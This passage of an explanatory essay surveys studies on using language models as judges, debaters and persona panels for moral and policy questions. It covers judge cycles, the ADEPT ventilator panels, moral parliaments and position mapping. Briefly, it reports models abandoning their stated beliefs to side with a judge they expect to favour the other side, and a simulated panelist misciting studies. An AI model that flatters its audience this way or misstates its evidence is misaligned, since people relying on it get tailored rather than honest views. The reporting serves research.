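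They tested three models on competition mathematics, hard multiple-choice questions and two chess tasks. The tournament beat three other ways of choosing a solution in 14 of 15 combinations of model and task. Splitting the comparison into aspects made a large difference. With GPT-5.2 on one set of mathematics problems, the tournament scored 82.7%, compared with 69.3% when a judge was asked only which solution was better and voted five times per match.

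On one chess task, in which the model has to complete a legal move, Guan and Du compared several formats using GPT-5.2:

| Format | Matches for eight candidates | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One solution, no tournament | 0 | 57.3% |
| Knockout | 7 | 70.0% |
| Swiss | 12 | 70.3% |
| Double elimination (out after two losses) | 14 or 15 | 72.3% |
| All-pairs | 28 | 75.7% |

No format could have scored above 80%, because the other 20% of problems had no correct candidate. The knockout achieved about two-thirds of the all-pairs contest's improvement with a quarter of the matches, which makes it a good choice if the department has many positions to compare. But the all-pairs contest got 17 more of the 300 problems right.

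The bracket had little effect on accuracy for this task, which stayed between 68.7% and 71.3% when Guan and Du drew it at random five times. They explain that most problems had several correct candidates, so an unlucky draw for one didn't remove the others. This doesn't apply to a list of moral positions, where each position appears only once and an unlucky draw can remove it entirely.

Guan and Du's evidence also doesn't rule out cycles when the aspects are combined. Each aspect judge gave consistent preferences in 89–98% of the groups of three candidates, but Guan and Du measured this for each aspect separately. A vote can produce a Condorcet cycle even when every ranking is perfectly consistent, as in the example above, where each of the three considerations would have scored 100%.

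They also showed that a user can change the winner by adding an aspect. Adding a judge that preferred concise solutions, and counting its vote three times, shortened the winning mathematics solutions by 8–16% with little loss of accuracy. A similar judge that preferred aggressive chess increased checks and captures by 36–42%. This is useful for someone who wants short proofs, but on the question about future people it gives whoever chooses the considerations and their weights a lot of influence over the verdict. If impartiality counted three times, it would outvote the other two considerations together and A would win.

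### How often model judges produce cycles

A judge who tossed a coin for each pair would produce a cycle among three options 25% of the time. Most model judges do much better. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) asked models to compare three other models' replies to the same instruction. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were inconsistent on 4–8% of instructions, with the highest rate when the three models were about equally good. GPT-3.5-Turbo's were inconsistent on 21–23%, little better than chance. For long answers to questions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5.

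The number of options affects how much cycles matter, even though these figures support the reply that they are too rare to worry about. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026), four models compared eight summaries of each of 30 documents. When the models judged coherence, only 0.8–4.1% of the groups of three summaries formed a cycle, yet 33–50% of the documents had at least one. When they judged fluency, the share of documents with a cycle reached 67% for one model. Eight summaries make 56 groups of three, so even a low rate can produce cycles in many documents. Six positions make only 20 such groups, but sixteen make 560, and a 4% rate would produce about 22 cycles among them.

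Most of these cycles would do no harm, since a cycle among positions that lose to everything else can't affect the winner. But cycles tend to occur among closely matched options. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) reports that Wang and colleagues (2026) found that 85–90% of inconsistencies involved ties, such as calling A equal to B and B equal to C while preferring A to C. People are most likely to hold a debate when the leading positions are closely matched, so the low average rates may understate the risk in those debates.

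Averaging can also hide cycles. Xu and colleagues found no cycles when they averaged over all the instructions. Their all-pairs contest among 20 models also agreed better with a ranking based on human votes than comparisons with one fixed model did. Averaging is fine for ranking models, but the department has only one question, so it can't rely on inconsistencies cancelling out over hundreds of questions.

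The best evidence on moral choices is less encouraging. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) gave five models pairs of one-sentence descriptions of wrongdoing and asked which was morally worse. Each description violated one of seven principles, such as fairness, loyalty or care for people's physical wellbeing. Each set covered all 21 pairs of principles, and each model judged six sets in two presentation orders, making 60 sets of choices.

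In 36 of the 60 sets, a single ranking fitted all the choices. Coin tosses would produce this in about one set in 400, so the models' choices were far from random, but the other 24 sets each contained at least one inconsistency. Only eight sets fitted a ranking with at least 90% probability on every choice. GPT-5.2 was the most consistent, with a single ranking fitting all the choices in ten of its 12 sets.

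Reversing the order of the two descriptions changed the ranking, or the inconsistencies, in 26 of 30 cases. In one of Grok's sets, physically harming people moved from the worst wrong to the second least bad. Averaging produced a consistent ranking for four of the five models, but for three of those four, that ranking matched none of the rankings in the individual sets.

Wasson and colleagues read the probabilities from the first word of the answer, so they had to turn off the models' reasoning. Models that reason first, or that are given arguments for both sides, might be more consistent. Nobody in these studies judged full debates between every pair of moral positions, so the rate for such a contest is unknown.

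### Errors and findings

An all-pairs contest lets the judge see a cycle, while a knockout would name a winner and give no sign that anything was wrong. But seeing the cycle doesn't show the judge how to resolve it. When Gupta and Kumar repaired cyclic rankings by reversing as few verdicts as possible, the results didn't reliably move closer to human rankings.

A cycle may be the right result. If impartiality, ease of use and protection from disaster matter equally, and only how each one ranks the positions counts, then no position is best, and a judge who names one is adding a preference that the criteria don't support. Chawla and colleagues offer some support for this view. They had seven models choose repeatedly between pairs, including pairs of people whom a runaway car might kill, and tested whether random noise around a single ranking could explain the inconsistencies. In nearly all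 cases it could not, even when the wording and order stayed the same. A mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted the choices better.

But the same method also found several rankings where only one order is true. For OLMo 3 7B, it inferred the equivalent of nearly five different rankings of American cities by population. At most one of those can be correct, so a mixture of rankings may reflect different errors as easily as different values. Wasson and colleagues also tested whether a mixture of rankings could explain their models' moral choices, and it could in only 13 of 60 sets. Their test was stricter because it required the probabilities to fit exactly, while Chawla and colleagues allowed for noise.

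The inequality behind that test gives the department a simple check, which is to add up the winning shares around the cycle. In the example each share is 2/3, so the total is 2. No mixture of consistent rankings can exceed that total, because any single ranking agrees with at most two of the three verdicts in a cycle. If a model judge, asked many times, prefers A to B, B to C and C to A in 80% of trials each, the total is 2.4, and at least part of the cycle must come from something other than conflicting considerations that each rank the positions consistently.

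A total of 2 or less doesn't prove that the cycle is real, since noise can produce one too. The department should therefore repeat the three debates with the speaking order reversed and ask the judge which consideration decided each one. If the cycle persists and the judge's reasons make sense, the department should conclude that A, B and C all beat D and that the judge has no overall ranking of the three.

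## Panels whose members speak for assigned standpoints

If the judge has no overall ranking of A, B and C, the department may learn more by asking who would choose which position, and why. It can do this with a panel of three or more debaters, each assigned a standpoint such as an ethical theory, a profession or a group affected by the decision. A standpoint doesn't have to determine which position the debater defends. An economist might defend B or C, and she might change her mind during the debate.

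Panel members disagree because someone assigned them different standpoints, even if a single model plays all of them, whereas identical copies in a multi-agent debate disagree mostly by chance. The department also has to decide whether it wants a vote, a compromise or a report of the disagreement.

### Two panels on who gets a ventilator

Zohny (2025), in *Simulating Ethics*, built a system called ADEPT that stages panels and takes a vote. He tried it on a dilemma familiar from the COVID-19 pandemic. A fictional health authority in England expects 58 patients who qualify for a ventilator within three days, but it has only 32 machines. The panel had to recommend one of four rules:

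- **Reassessment:** give the ventilators to the patients most likely to survive, check every 48 hours, and move a ventilator to somebody else if its user gets much worse.
- **Lottery:** rank patients by the same survival score, and if some tie for the last ventilator, draw lots, with an extra ticket for health staff and people from the most deprived areas.
- **Single allocation:** allocate once by survival score, and never take a ventilator from one patient to give it to another.
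- **Key workers:** reassess as in the first rule, but add a point to the scores of essential workers.

OpenAI's o3 model played all six members. Each had a written profile with a guiding principle, typical questions, criteria for deciding and moves to avoid. The members made opening statements, replied to one another and voted by secret ballot. Zohny then replaced the Catholic bioethicist and the care ethicist with a legal adviser and a deontologist, who holds that some acts are wrong whatever their results.

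| Member | Vote on the first panel | Vote on the second panel |
|---|---|---|
| Disability-rights advocate | Lottery | Lottery |
| Intensive-care nurse | Reassessment | Lottery |
| Consequentialist | Reassessment | Lottery |
| Virtue ethicist | Lottery | Single allocation |
| Catholic bioethicist | Lottery | (not on the panel) |
| Care ethicist | Lottery | (not on the panel) |
| Deontologist | (not on the panel) | Single allocation |
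| Legal adviser | (not on the panel) | Lottery |

Both panels chose the lottery by four votes to two, but with different coalitions. According to Zohny's summary, four continuing members changed their final positions, but the recorded votes show that only three did, because the disability-rights advocate chose the lottery both times.

The panelists' reasons changed too. On the first panel, the nurse wanted to be able to move ventilators away from patients who were no longer benefiting. On the second, she valued the lottery because it wouldn't force staff to take a ventilator from a patient who was improving. The virtue ethicist went from praising the lottery's fairness to treating each ventilator as a promise to the patient. The deontologist rejected the lottery because its extra tickets treat people unequally.

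The two panels reached the same result, but the first opposed moving ventilators between patients by four to two, and the second opposed it unanimously. These counts include the lottery's supporters, who on both panels took the lottery rule to forbid such moves, although its text doesn't mention withdrawing ventilators. On that reading, the lottery and the single allocation differ mainly in what happens when patients tie for the last machine.

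### What two runs can show

ADEPT's transcripts show that a model can keep six standpoints fairly distinct and produce objections that a hospital committee might want to check. They don't show that the new members caused the changed votes, because Zohny ran each panel only once and the model's replies vary from run to run. If each of the four continuing members chose between two rules with equal probability, three or more would change their votes between two runs about 31% of the time, even with the same membership.

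Zohny's plain-language account, the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Press Replay on Ethics*, attributes the nurse's switch to the legal adviser's warnings. This is possible, but the nurse was a fresh instance of the model on each panel, so she didn't change her mind during a debate. The reasons Zohny quotes for her second vote concern the bond between nurse and patient, not the law. Because the second panel had two new members, we can't tell which of them influenced her vote.

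A better test would use several models, run each panel dozens of times, change one member at a time and add a vote before the discussion starts. As Zohny acknowledges, o3 may lean towards solutions that look fair and uncontroversial, which would explain why both panels chose the same rule.

Readers would also have to check the members' facts. The care ethicist cited studies that don't support what she attributed to them. The consequentialist gave two estimates that contradict each other unless they cover different periods. On the first panel, she claimed that reassessment would save six to nine more people than a fixed allocation. On the second, she said the lottery would reduce the number of survivors by less than 2%, which is at most about one person if the total is 58 patients, and that greater public trust and fewer lawsuits would make up for it. Zohny notes that she never explained where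 her figures came from.

### Discussion can shift a moral verdict

ADEPT took no vote before the discussion, so it can't show whether the discussion changed any member's vote. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) compared moral judgements with and without discussion. It ran the experiment with six models, and each discussion was between copies of one model, without assigned standpoints.

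The models rated, from 1 to 7, how acceptable it is to break a moral rule for the greater good, for example by pushing one person to their death to save five. In one condition, a model answered alone. In the other, two or three copies of the model were told to work towards a shared judgement, discussed the dilemma for six rounds, and then each rated it privately.

Keshmirian and colleagues estimated the effect of discussion as a number *β*, which changes the odds of a rating above any given point on the scale:

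odds after discussion = e<sup>*β*</sup> × odds when alone

Across all the dilemmas, discussion multiplied the odds of a higher rating by about 1.4 (*β* = 0.31). For dilemmas about harming somebody directly, it multiplied the odds by 1.8 (*β* = 0.59). If a model working alone had a 30% chance of rating such an act 5 or higher, the chance after discussion would be about 44%. Ratings did not change significantly for indirect harm, such as flipping a switch that kills one person and saves several.

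All six models shifted in the same direction. The estimates ranged from 0.57 for GPT-4.1 to 1.65 for Gemma 3. An estimate of 1.65 means the odds were about five times higher. For GPT-4.1, the effect was significant only in groups of three. Pairs and groups of three didn't differ significantly overall. Earlier experiments had found a similar shift in groups of people.

It is less clear why the models shifted. Keshmirian and colleagues report that groups became more impartial between strangers and people close to them, but their table shows impartiality falling in five of the six models and willingness to use harm as a means rising in five. The table's signs may be reversed, which would fit their account better. In that case, though, most groups became less willing to endorse harm as a general principle while accepting more of it in particular cases.

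The comparison is also limited because the solo models didn't reconsider their answers over six rounds. Some of the change may therefore come from reconsidering, which produced much of the agreement in Shu's experiment. The instruction to seek a shared judgement may also have contributed.

Members might gradually soften C's ban on grave harm as they talk, which is another reason to record their first answers. However, ADEPT's second panel was stricter than its first about taking a ventilator from one patient to save another. Keshmirian and colleagues suggest that assigning different starting positions might weaken or strengthen the shift, but they didn't test this.

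### Playing a part

A standpoint can affect a verdict before the discussion begins. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) gave four models 500 personas, which combined age, gender, country, social class, political ideology and personality. The models judged 131 Reddit disputes that had divided people, rating blame from 1 (the writer is clearly at fault) to 5 (the others are).

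Ideology and personality made the most difference. Personas from the libertarian left blamed the writer least and those from the authoritarian right blamed the writer most, while social class had no significant effect. Three of the four models still tended to blame the writer whichever persona they played. A department that has one model play six personas may therefore get stronger or weaker versions of the model's usual answer rather than six independent views.

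GPT-4o's ratings changed a lot when it spoke as one of the people involved in a dispute. They averaged 2.72 when it judged from outside, 3.30 when it spoke as the writer and 1.82 when it spoke as the writer's opponent. The same might happen if the department asks one member to speak for today's taxpayers and another for people alive in 200 years. That's fine if the department wants to hear each side's best case, but if it counts the members' votes, the result will depend heavily on how many seats each group gets.

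Liu and colleagues then staged debates between pairs of personas that had disagreed. Libertarian personas, and those high in openness or agreeableness, reached agreement more often, while personas low in openness or agreeableness more often kept their original view. The models gave higher probability to their chosen ratings as a debate went on, whether or not they had changed them, so a member's growing confidence doesn't mean that its opinion is well founded. Liu and colleagues leave debates among larger groups to future work.

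### Arguing for a position the model doesn't favour

A model on a panel may also have to defend a position that it would reject if asked directly. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) studied this in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*. They asked four models 300 questions of opinion, mostly moral dilemmas, and kept the 145 on which each model's answer stayed the same when the wording changed. They treated that answer as the model's belief. The models then debated both sides of each question, with a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge.

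All four models won more often when they defended the side they believed. But when GPT-5 compared individual arguments from the same debater without knowing which side the debater believed, it rated the arguments against the debater's belief as clearer and more relevant. Carro and colleagues suggest that defending a false claim may take more effort and so produce more elaborate arguments, as it sometimes does in people, though they doubt how far this applies to AI.

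A simpler explanation for the wins may be that the judge shared many of the debaters' beliefs, so debaters won more often with their favoured positions even if they argued no better for them. The judge picked the same side in about 85% of its repeated verdicts on a question, whoever was debating, which suggests that its own opinion mattered a lot. The study can't determine whether shared beliefs or better arguments explain the wins.

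The alternative is to let the members choose their positions. When Carro and colleagues did this and described a judge whose views opposed the models' own, the models often abandoned their belief for the side the judge seemed likely to prefer. They rarely did so when the judge wasn't described. Assigning positions prevents models from choosing a side to please the judge. The department could also have each model take a turn defending D, in case one is particularly bad at it.

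### Reporting that the panel doesn't agree

Both ADEPT panels had to end in a vote. *KITA AI*, a system for discussing public policy, is meant to describe the disagreement instead. It has three required modules, each of which adds to a shared transcript (Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues, 2026).

The first module turns a description of the policy problem into a roster of stakeholders. A language model generates demographic characteristics and a value system for each one, or the user supplies them. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues warn that later modules cannot add a stakeholder who is missing from the roster.

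The second module runs the debate as a formal dialogue. Members state their proposals in the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's format, which separates the claim, the evidence for it, and the rule that connects the two. A member who objects must quote the argument it attacks. If nobody answers the objection, the defending side concedes it.

The program records the arguments as a graph, with each argument as a point and each objection as an arrow. Suppose the member for B proposes to discount future harms by 1% a year, and the member for A objects that a person's date of birth can't make her suffering less important. If B replies that the discount only reflects the chance that she will never exist, and nobody answers, the reply defeats the objection and the proposal survives. If A answers that this chance is much smaller than 1% a year, and B has no response, the objection stands and defeats the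 proposal.

This way of deciding which arguments survive comes from the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung. In a stalemate, where A and B each have an objection to the other that neither can defeat, Dung's theory allows two consistent outcomes, one in which A stands and one in which B does. A cautious reader would accept neither A nor B. No majority is needed to break the tie, and the graph shows which objections caused it.

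The third module produces reports that assess the proposals under several value systems, such as a philosophical tradition or the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals. A minister could see, for example, that proposal C does well on avoiding disasters and badly on treating generations equally. Two optional modules gather background information from the internet and simulate a policy's effects.

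Mayoral-Macau and colleagues treat non-convergence, the panel's failure to agree, as a result that the system should explain. This suits questions like the one about future people, because an official choosing between A and C needs to know what she would give up. However, a model may leave an objection unanswered only because it overlooked it, and counting silence as a concession would treat that oversight as a finding.

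Mayoral-Macau and colleagues describe three ways of using the system: analysing a new policy problem, trying to reproduce the outcome of a past debate using only information from before it ended, and altering that past problem to see whether the proposals change. The alterations help guard against the model reproducing the real outcome from its training data. They report no results from any of these uses, so they leave open whether the reports help officials decide, whether a second run would produce the same disagreements, and whether real members of the groups would recognise their own views. They say that nobody should treat the output as a public consultation.

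### A neutral manager

Political scientists were thinking about unequal advocates long before anyone built AI panels. George (1972), in *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy*, wanted American presidents to make use of disagreement among their officials instead of suppressing it. He gave the president three tasks:

1. Make sure that somebody argues for each of the interesting options.
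2. Make up for differences in the resources that advocates need to argue well.
3. Find and correct faults in the process before they affect the decision.

George wanted the president's national security adviser to manage this day to day. The adviser shouldn't also recommend policies, defend them in public, protect the president's political power or carry out decisions, since each of these jobs would give him a reason to favour one side. George wrote that some advocates are more powerful than others because of resources such as access to the president, responsibility for carrying out a policy, and allies in Congress or the media.

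The AI equivalents might be a stronger model, a better set of sources or a longer speech. If the debater for D kept making claims without evidence, a manager could give it a search tool or a more capable model. But it is hard to tell whether the advocate or the position is weak. Helping D's debater find a good argument it had missed makes the debate fairer, but giving it more and more help because the arguments for D are poor would create false balance.

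A manager may also stop being neutral. Moens (1990), in *Foreign Policy Under Carter*, tested George's model on four episodes from Jimmy Carter's presidency, including arms negotiations with the Soviet Union and the fall of the Shah of Iran. In Moens's view, the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, went from broker to advocate. An AI manager could do the same less visibly, for example by summarising its preferred position more sympathetically than the others.

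George's advocates also differed from AI panel members in being officials with real responsibilities, many of whom would have to carry out whatever policy the president chose. A model told to defend D is closer to a devil's advocate, someone who argues against a plan without necessarily believing the objections. George cited an account of how such critics became "domesticated" during the Vietnam War. *Harnessing Conflict in Foreign Policy Making*, which reviews three decades of later research, is somewhat more favorable to devil's advocates. It concludes that they help encourage diverse views and reduce conformity, although the practice is hard to carry out well.

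### A parliament of moral theories

ADEPT gave every standpoint one vote. In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) suggest that a person who is unsure which moral theory to follow imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is to be right. The philosopher Nick Bostrom first proposed the idea in 2006.

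The undecided judge from the earlier examples could fill a 100-seat parliament with 30 delegates for A, 27 for B, 23 for C and 20 for D. Ten seats would be more practical for an AI panel, but her shares would then be 3, 2.7, 2.3 and 2 seats. One way to round them is to first give each position its whole number of seats, which fills nine, and then give the last seat to the position with the largest remaining fraction. That position is B, so A and B get three seats each, and C and D get two each.

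Proportional seats also prevent an organiser from strengthening a position by splitting it. Suppose the organiser adds A2, the near-duplicate of A from the vote-splitting example, and the judge divides her 30% for A into 18% for A and 12% for A2. With one seat per position, adding A2 would raise A's side from a quarter of the seats to two-fifths. In the ten-seat parliament, A gets two seats and A2 gets one, so together they have the same three seats that A had alone.

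Delegates can trade votes and propose compromises before the vote. Newberry and Ord tentatively favour proportional-chances voting, in which an option with 20% of the votes has a 20% chance of winning. That rule gives a majority a reason to negotiate with even a small minority.

Suppose the delegates can also vote for a package that combines C's ban on grave harm with B's discount for everything else, or for a capped package that limits the burden this can place on people alive today. The scores below are invented. They show how good each outcome is by each delegate's own standards, from 0 (worst) to 100 (best).

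| Delegates for | Seats | A | B | C | D | Package | Capped package |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 100 | 60 | 40 | 0 | 80 | 70 |
| B | 3 | 50 | 100 | 40 | 0 | 85 | 75 |
| C | 2 | 60 | 20 | 100 | 0 | 90 | 80 |
| D | 2 | 0 | 30 | 60 | 100 | 20 | 45 |

If all the delegates vote for their own positions, A and B each have a 30% chance of winning, and C and D each have 20%. The delegates for A can expect

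0.3 × 100 + 0.3 × 60 + 0.2 × 40 + 0.2 × 0 = 56

The same calculation gives 53 for B's delegates, 44 for C's and 41 for D's. If the eight delegates for A, B and C all back the package instead, their expected scores rise to 64, 68 and 72, while D's falls to 36. But D still has a 20% chance of winning, which the other eight regard as the worst outcome. They do better still by offering the capped package, which everyone prefers to both the original lottery and the eight-member deal. Under ordinary majority voting, the eight could have passed the first package and ignored D's delegates.

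Delegates never have to compare their scores with those of another theory. This matters because there is no agreement on how many points on a utilitarian's scale equal one broken promise on a deontologist's. A theory also can't dominate the parliament by rating every issue as extremely important, since its number of delegates depends only on how likely it is to be right.

The drawback is that an option with very little support might win the lottery. Newberry and Ord address this by having the delegates bargain as if the vote were a lottery, and then choosing the option with the most votes. This deception isn't a problem when the delegates are imaginary, but an organiser who used language models would have to give them misleading instructions, and the deception might fail on a model trained on descriptions of the method.

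The parliament's votes can also cycle, like other majority votes. Newberry and Ord point out that it can make a poor series of choices if it treats each decision separately. D's delegates might accept strict rules on nuclear waste in return for lower spending on flood defences, but they can't make that trade if the two questions come up in different years. Settling all the decisions together would solve the problem in theory but be far too complicated in practice.

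Some decisions don't need a single winner. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, discuss dividing charitable donations so that each charity's share reflects your credence in the theories that recommend it. The department could divide a research budget this way, but not a decision about whether to build a flood barrier.

### AI delegates

Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler have proposed turning the moral parliament into an AI system. Each delegate would consist of three models: one to write an answer that fits the delegate's moral theory, one to edit the other delegates' answers, and one to score every answer from 0 to 1. Once every delegate had edited all the others' answers, the system would multiply each delegate's scores by the credence in its theory, add up the results for each answer and pick the answer with the highest total.

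They tested only the scoring. They gave Claude, Bard and ChatGPT 40 sample answers that people had already scored according to deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics, then asked the models to score 20 more. The error was 57.3% lower than when the models gave a single moral score without examples. But the comparison changed both the number of scores and the use of examples, so the improvement may come from the 40 examples rather than from having three theories.

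Adding up the scores also assumes that 0.8 from a utilitarian means the same as 0.8 from a deontologist, an assumption the moral parliament was supposed to avoid. Newberry and Ord describe this kind of scoring as a different method, with ratings from each theory and no bargaining. The editing stage is the closest Ouwerx and colleagues come to negotiation, but they worry that a delegate might use it to insert its own answer, for example by adding that the previous answer is immoral and recommending something else.

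## Listing the positions before the argument starts

A moral parliament can include only the positions on its list, and KITA AI's debates are limited by its roster in the same way. Motions and pairwise contests also need someone to list the positions first. A position map is a list or graph of the positions on a question and how they relate. The organiser makes it as a separate step before anyone argues.

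### From statements to positions

Suppose the government department asks officials, philosophers and members of the public what it owes people alive in 200 years, and gets several hundred short statements back. It can turn them into a map in five steps:

1. Gather candidate positions widely, without judging them yet.
2. Merge statements that give the same answer in different words.
3. Split any position whose supporters would disagree about a test case.
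4. Record what each position accepts and denies.
5. Choose which positions get a debater and which claims to debate.

Merging near-duplicate positions shortens the list considerably. "A life in 2226 matters as much as a life today" and "Your date of birth is morally irrelevant" both become position A, as does the near-duplicate A2, which then can't split A's vote. *DOCKET* (2026), a benchmark built from public comments on proposed American regulations, found about 78 ways of framing the issue in each set of roughly a dozen comments, and about 25 after merging near-duplicates. It compares a model's framings with people's by having a judging model label each pair as the same, related, opposing or different, and counts only "same" as a match. The department should be as strict when merging, because A and B are closely related but call for spending money differently.

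A single position may also need to be split in two. Some of B's supporters discount future harms because the people concerned may never exist, or may be richer than us. Others think a harm matters less simply because it comes later. The department can ask both groups about a case in which the people of 2226 will certainly exist and will be no richer than we are. The first group would stop discounting, so it agrees with A about how much people count and differs only about the facts. The second group would keep discounting, so it keeps the label B on the map. Its members may disagree about whether to discount at 1% or 2% a year, but this is a difference of degree, which the map can record as a range.

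### An answer that rejects the question

Some statements won't answer the question. One might say that the question is badly put, because a government has no dealings with people two centuries away, and that its duty is to hold the country in trust and pass it to the next generation in good order. This is position E. It should be listed separately, for reasons the fourth step explains. A hurried organiser might discard it as off topic, or file it under D because both deny that the government owes anything to the people of 2226.

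| Claim | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alive in 200 years have claims on today's government | accepts | accepts | accepts | denies | denies |
| Their interests go on the same scale as ours | accepts | accepts | denies | denies | denies |
| A harm counts for less simply because it comes later | denies | accepts | denies | – | – |
| We may cause them grave harm if we gain enough by it | accepts | accepts | denies | accepts | denies |

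A dash means the claim doesn't arise. E denies the last claim because a government that stores up a disaster isn't passing on the country in good order, whereas D has no duty that would rule out storing up a disaster. The motion "We owe future people something" would put D and E on the same side, although E, unlike D, gives the government a reason to build a flood barrier that lasts 200 years.

The table also helps with the fifth step. A and B differ on one claim, as do C and E, and D and E, so a debate between any of these pairs would have a single subject. A and E differ on three claims, so a judge who preferred A might not know which of the three had persuaded her. The department could also debate the four claims themselves, which would take four debates instead of the ten needed to compare every pair of positions. The judge's verdicts might then not match any column. If she decided that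 future people have claims, that their interests don't go on our scale, and that we may nevertheless harm them gravely for our own gain, she would either have contradicted herself or found a position missing from the map.

If a model fills in the table, somebody should check it for false certainty. *CLASH* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on 345 high-stakes dilemmas, each with descriptions of characters who held different values. The models had to say whether a character would find an action acceptable. GPT-5 was right 95% of the time when the character saw both sides but leaned one way, and 24% of the time when the character was evenly torn and the right answer was "ambiguous". The best model got 63% of the ambiguous cases right. Newer models may do better, but a table that marks undecided people as "accepts" or "denies" would misrepresent the disagreement.

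### Asking people for their positions

In the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, experts answer a series of anonymous questionnaires and see the group's answers between rounds. The aim is usually for their views to converge. Murray Turoff's *The Design of a Policy Delphi* (1970) adapted the method to draw out the strongest opposing views on a policy instead, with the evidence for each, so that a decision-maker could choose among them. In a policy Delphi, participants list the issues and options, rate the options, explain their ratings where they disagree, assess one another's reasons and then rate the options again.

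In a fuller account from 1975, Turoff had participants rate desirability and feasibility separately, on four-point scales with no neutral midpoint. Separate ratings would help the department because an official who thinks A is right but unaffordable may otherwise be recorded as supporting B. Anonymity should also reduce conformity, although the department should still keep the first round. Turoff describes the procedure and gives reasons for it, but doesn't test whether it leads to better decisions.

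Deliberative mapping adds scores to the list of options. In *Deliberative Mapping*, Burgess, Stirling and colleagues (2007) tried it on the shortage of kidneys for transplant in the United Kingdom. Specialists and panels of citizens appraised the same set of options, including transplants from animals, and could add their own. They chose their own criteria, gave each option an optimistic and a pessimistic score on each criterion, and weighted the criteria by importance.

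Suppose a citizen gives protection from disaster a weight of 0.6 and ease of use a weight of 0.4. She scores C between 70 and 90 on protection and between 40 and 60 on ease, so its total runs from

0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 40 = 58 to 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 60 = 78

If A scores 50 to 80 on protection and 20 to 40 on ease, its total runs from 38 to 64. C looks better to her, but the ranges overlap, so A could still score higher if it does well and C does badly. A department that collected only her ranking would not learn this. The output shows which options do well, by whose criteria and with how much uncertainty. Burgess and colleagues concluded that citizens could take part in a technical appraisal alongside specialists, but a trial like this can't show whether mapping leads to better decisions than ordinary discussion.

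Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine also begins with people's own views. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) had small groups of people in the United Kingdom write private opinions on a political question. A language model drafted several statements for the group, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. A program combined the predicted rankings using the Schulze method, a voting rule based on pairwise comparisons that can pick a winner even when the group's preferences form a cycle, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. The members then criticised the winning draft, and the machine revised it.

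More than 5,000 people took part across the experiments. They preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points after the exchange. The revised statements also gave some weight to minority critics.

This is an impressive result for a tool that looks for common ground, but a map should show where people differ. People who hold A, B or C might all endorse the statement that the government should take the claims of future people seriously. That statement reflects the first row of the table and hides the other three. For mapping, the most useful part of the Habermas Machine is probably the set of private opinions it starts from.

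### Asking a model for the list

Asking a model to name the positions would be much cheaper. In *DebateQA*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026) built a test of how well models do this. They collected 2,941 debatable questions, such as whether birth order affects personality, and retrieved three to five documents on each from domains such as .gov and .edu. GPT-4 extracted the points of view and wrote an explanation of each, and human annotators removed the faulty ones.

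Their measure of "perspective diversity" asks how easily a small language model could reconstruct these reference answers after reading the answer under test. It uses perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text easy to predict. For a text of *N* tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × the sum of log *P*(each token))

If the small model gave every token a probability of 1/3, the perplexity would be 3. Higher probabilities give a lower perplexity, so a lower score is better. With one small model as the evaluator, GPT-4o scored 3.07 and the weakest model, Qwen2 0.5B, scored 6.56.

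The scores closely follow the length of the answers. The five best-scoring models were the five that wrote most, and average length ranged widely, with GPT-4o at 434 tokens and Qwen2 0.5B at 72. Longer answers have room for more views, but they also give the small model more words to work from. Xu and colleagues found that the measure agreed well with human rankings (a correlation of 0.83), although people may also be impressed by length. More usefully for an organiser, asking for a comprehensive answer improved GPT-4o mini's score from 3.91 to 2.13, which was better than GPT-4o's score without that request.

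Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, let people decide what the positions were. Their 1,208 American participants each answered three of 60 questions in their own words, voted on other participants' statements, and rated how well answers from eight models represented their own view. A program grouped people who voted alike, and each group counted as one viewpoint. A model covered a viewpoint if its group gave the answer an average of at least 4 out of 5. The score for a question is

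coverage = viewpoints covered / all viewpoints

On gun control, the votes produced six viewpoints. An answer that represented only support for stricter laws (61% of participants) and one mixed position (5%) would score 2/6, or 0.33. Weighting each viewpoint by its share of participants would raise the score to about 0.66.

The eight models averaged between 0.35 and 0.41 on the unweighted score. Taking the best of the eight answers for each viewpoint raised coverage to 0.69, so a department should ask several models, though some of that gain may come from having eight chances to reach the threshold. Models that an earlier study had found more politically neutral tended to cover fewer viewpoints. The correlation of −0.41 is weak evidence because it comes from only seven models, but it makes sense, since a bland answer can avoid offending people while representing almost nobody's views. The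 scores probably understate what a model could do if asked outright for a list of positions, as the effect of prompting in *DebateQA* suggests.

Models also tend to argue from fewer values. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,618 dilemmas from the "Am I the Asshole" community and collected as many verdicts on each, with reasons, as people had given. The models' ten most common values made up 81.6% of the values in their reasons, compared with 35.2% for people's ten most common. Nine values were on both lists, so the models were citing the popular values and neglecting the rest. Autonomy alone made up 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's.

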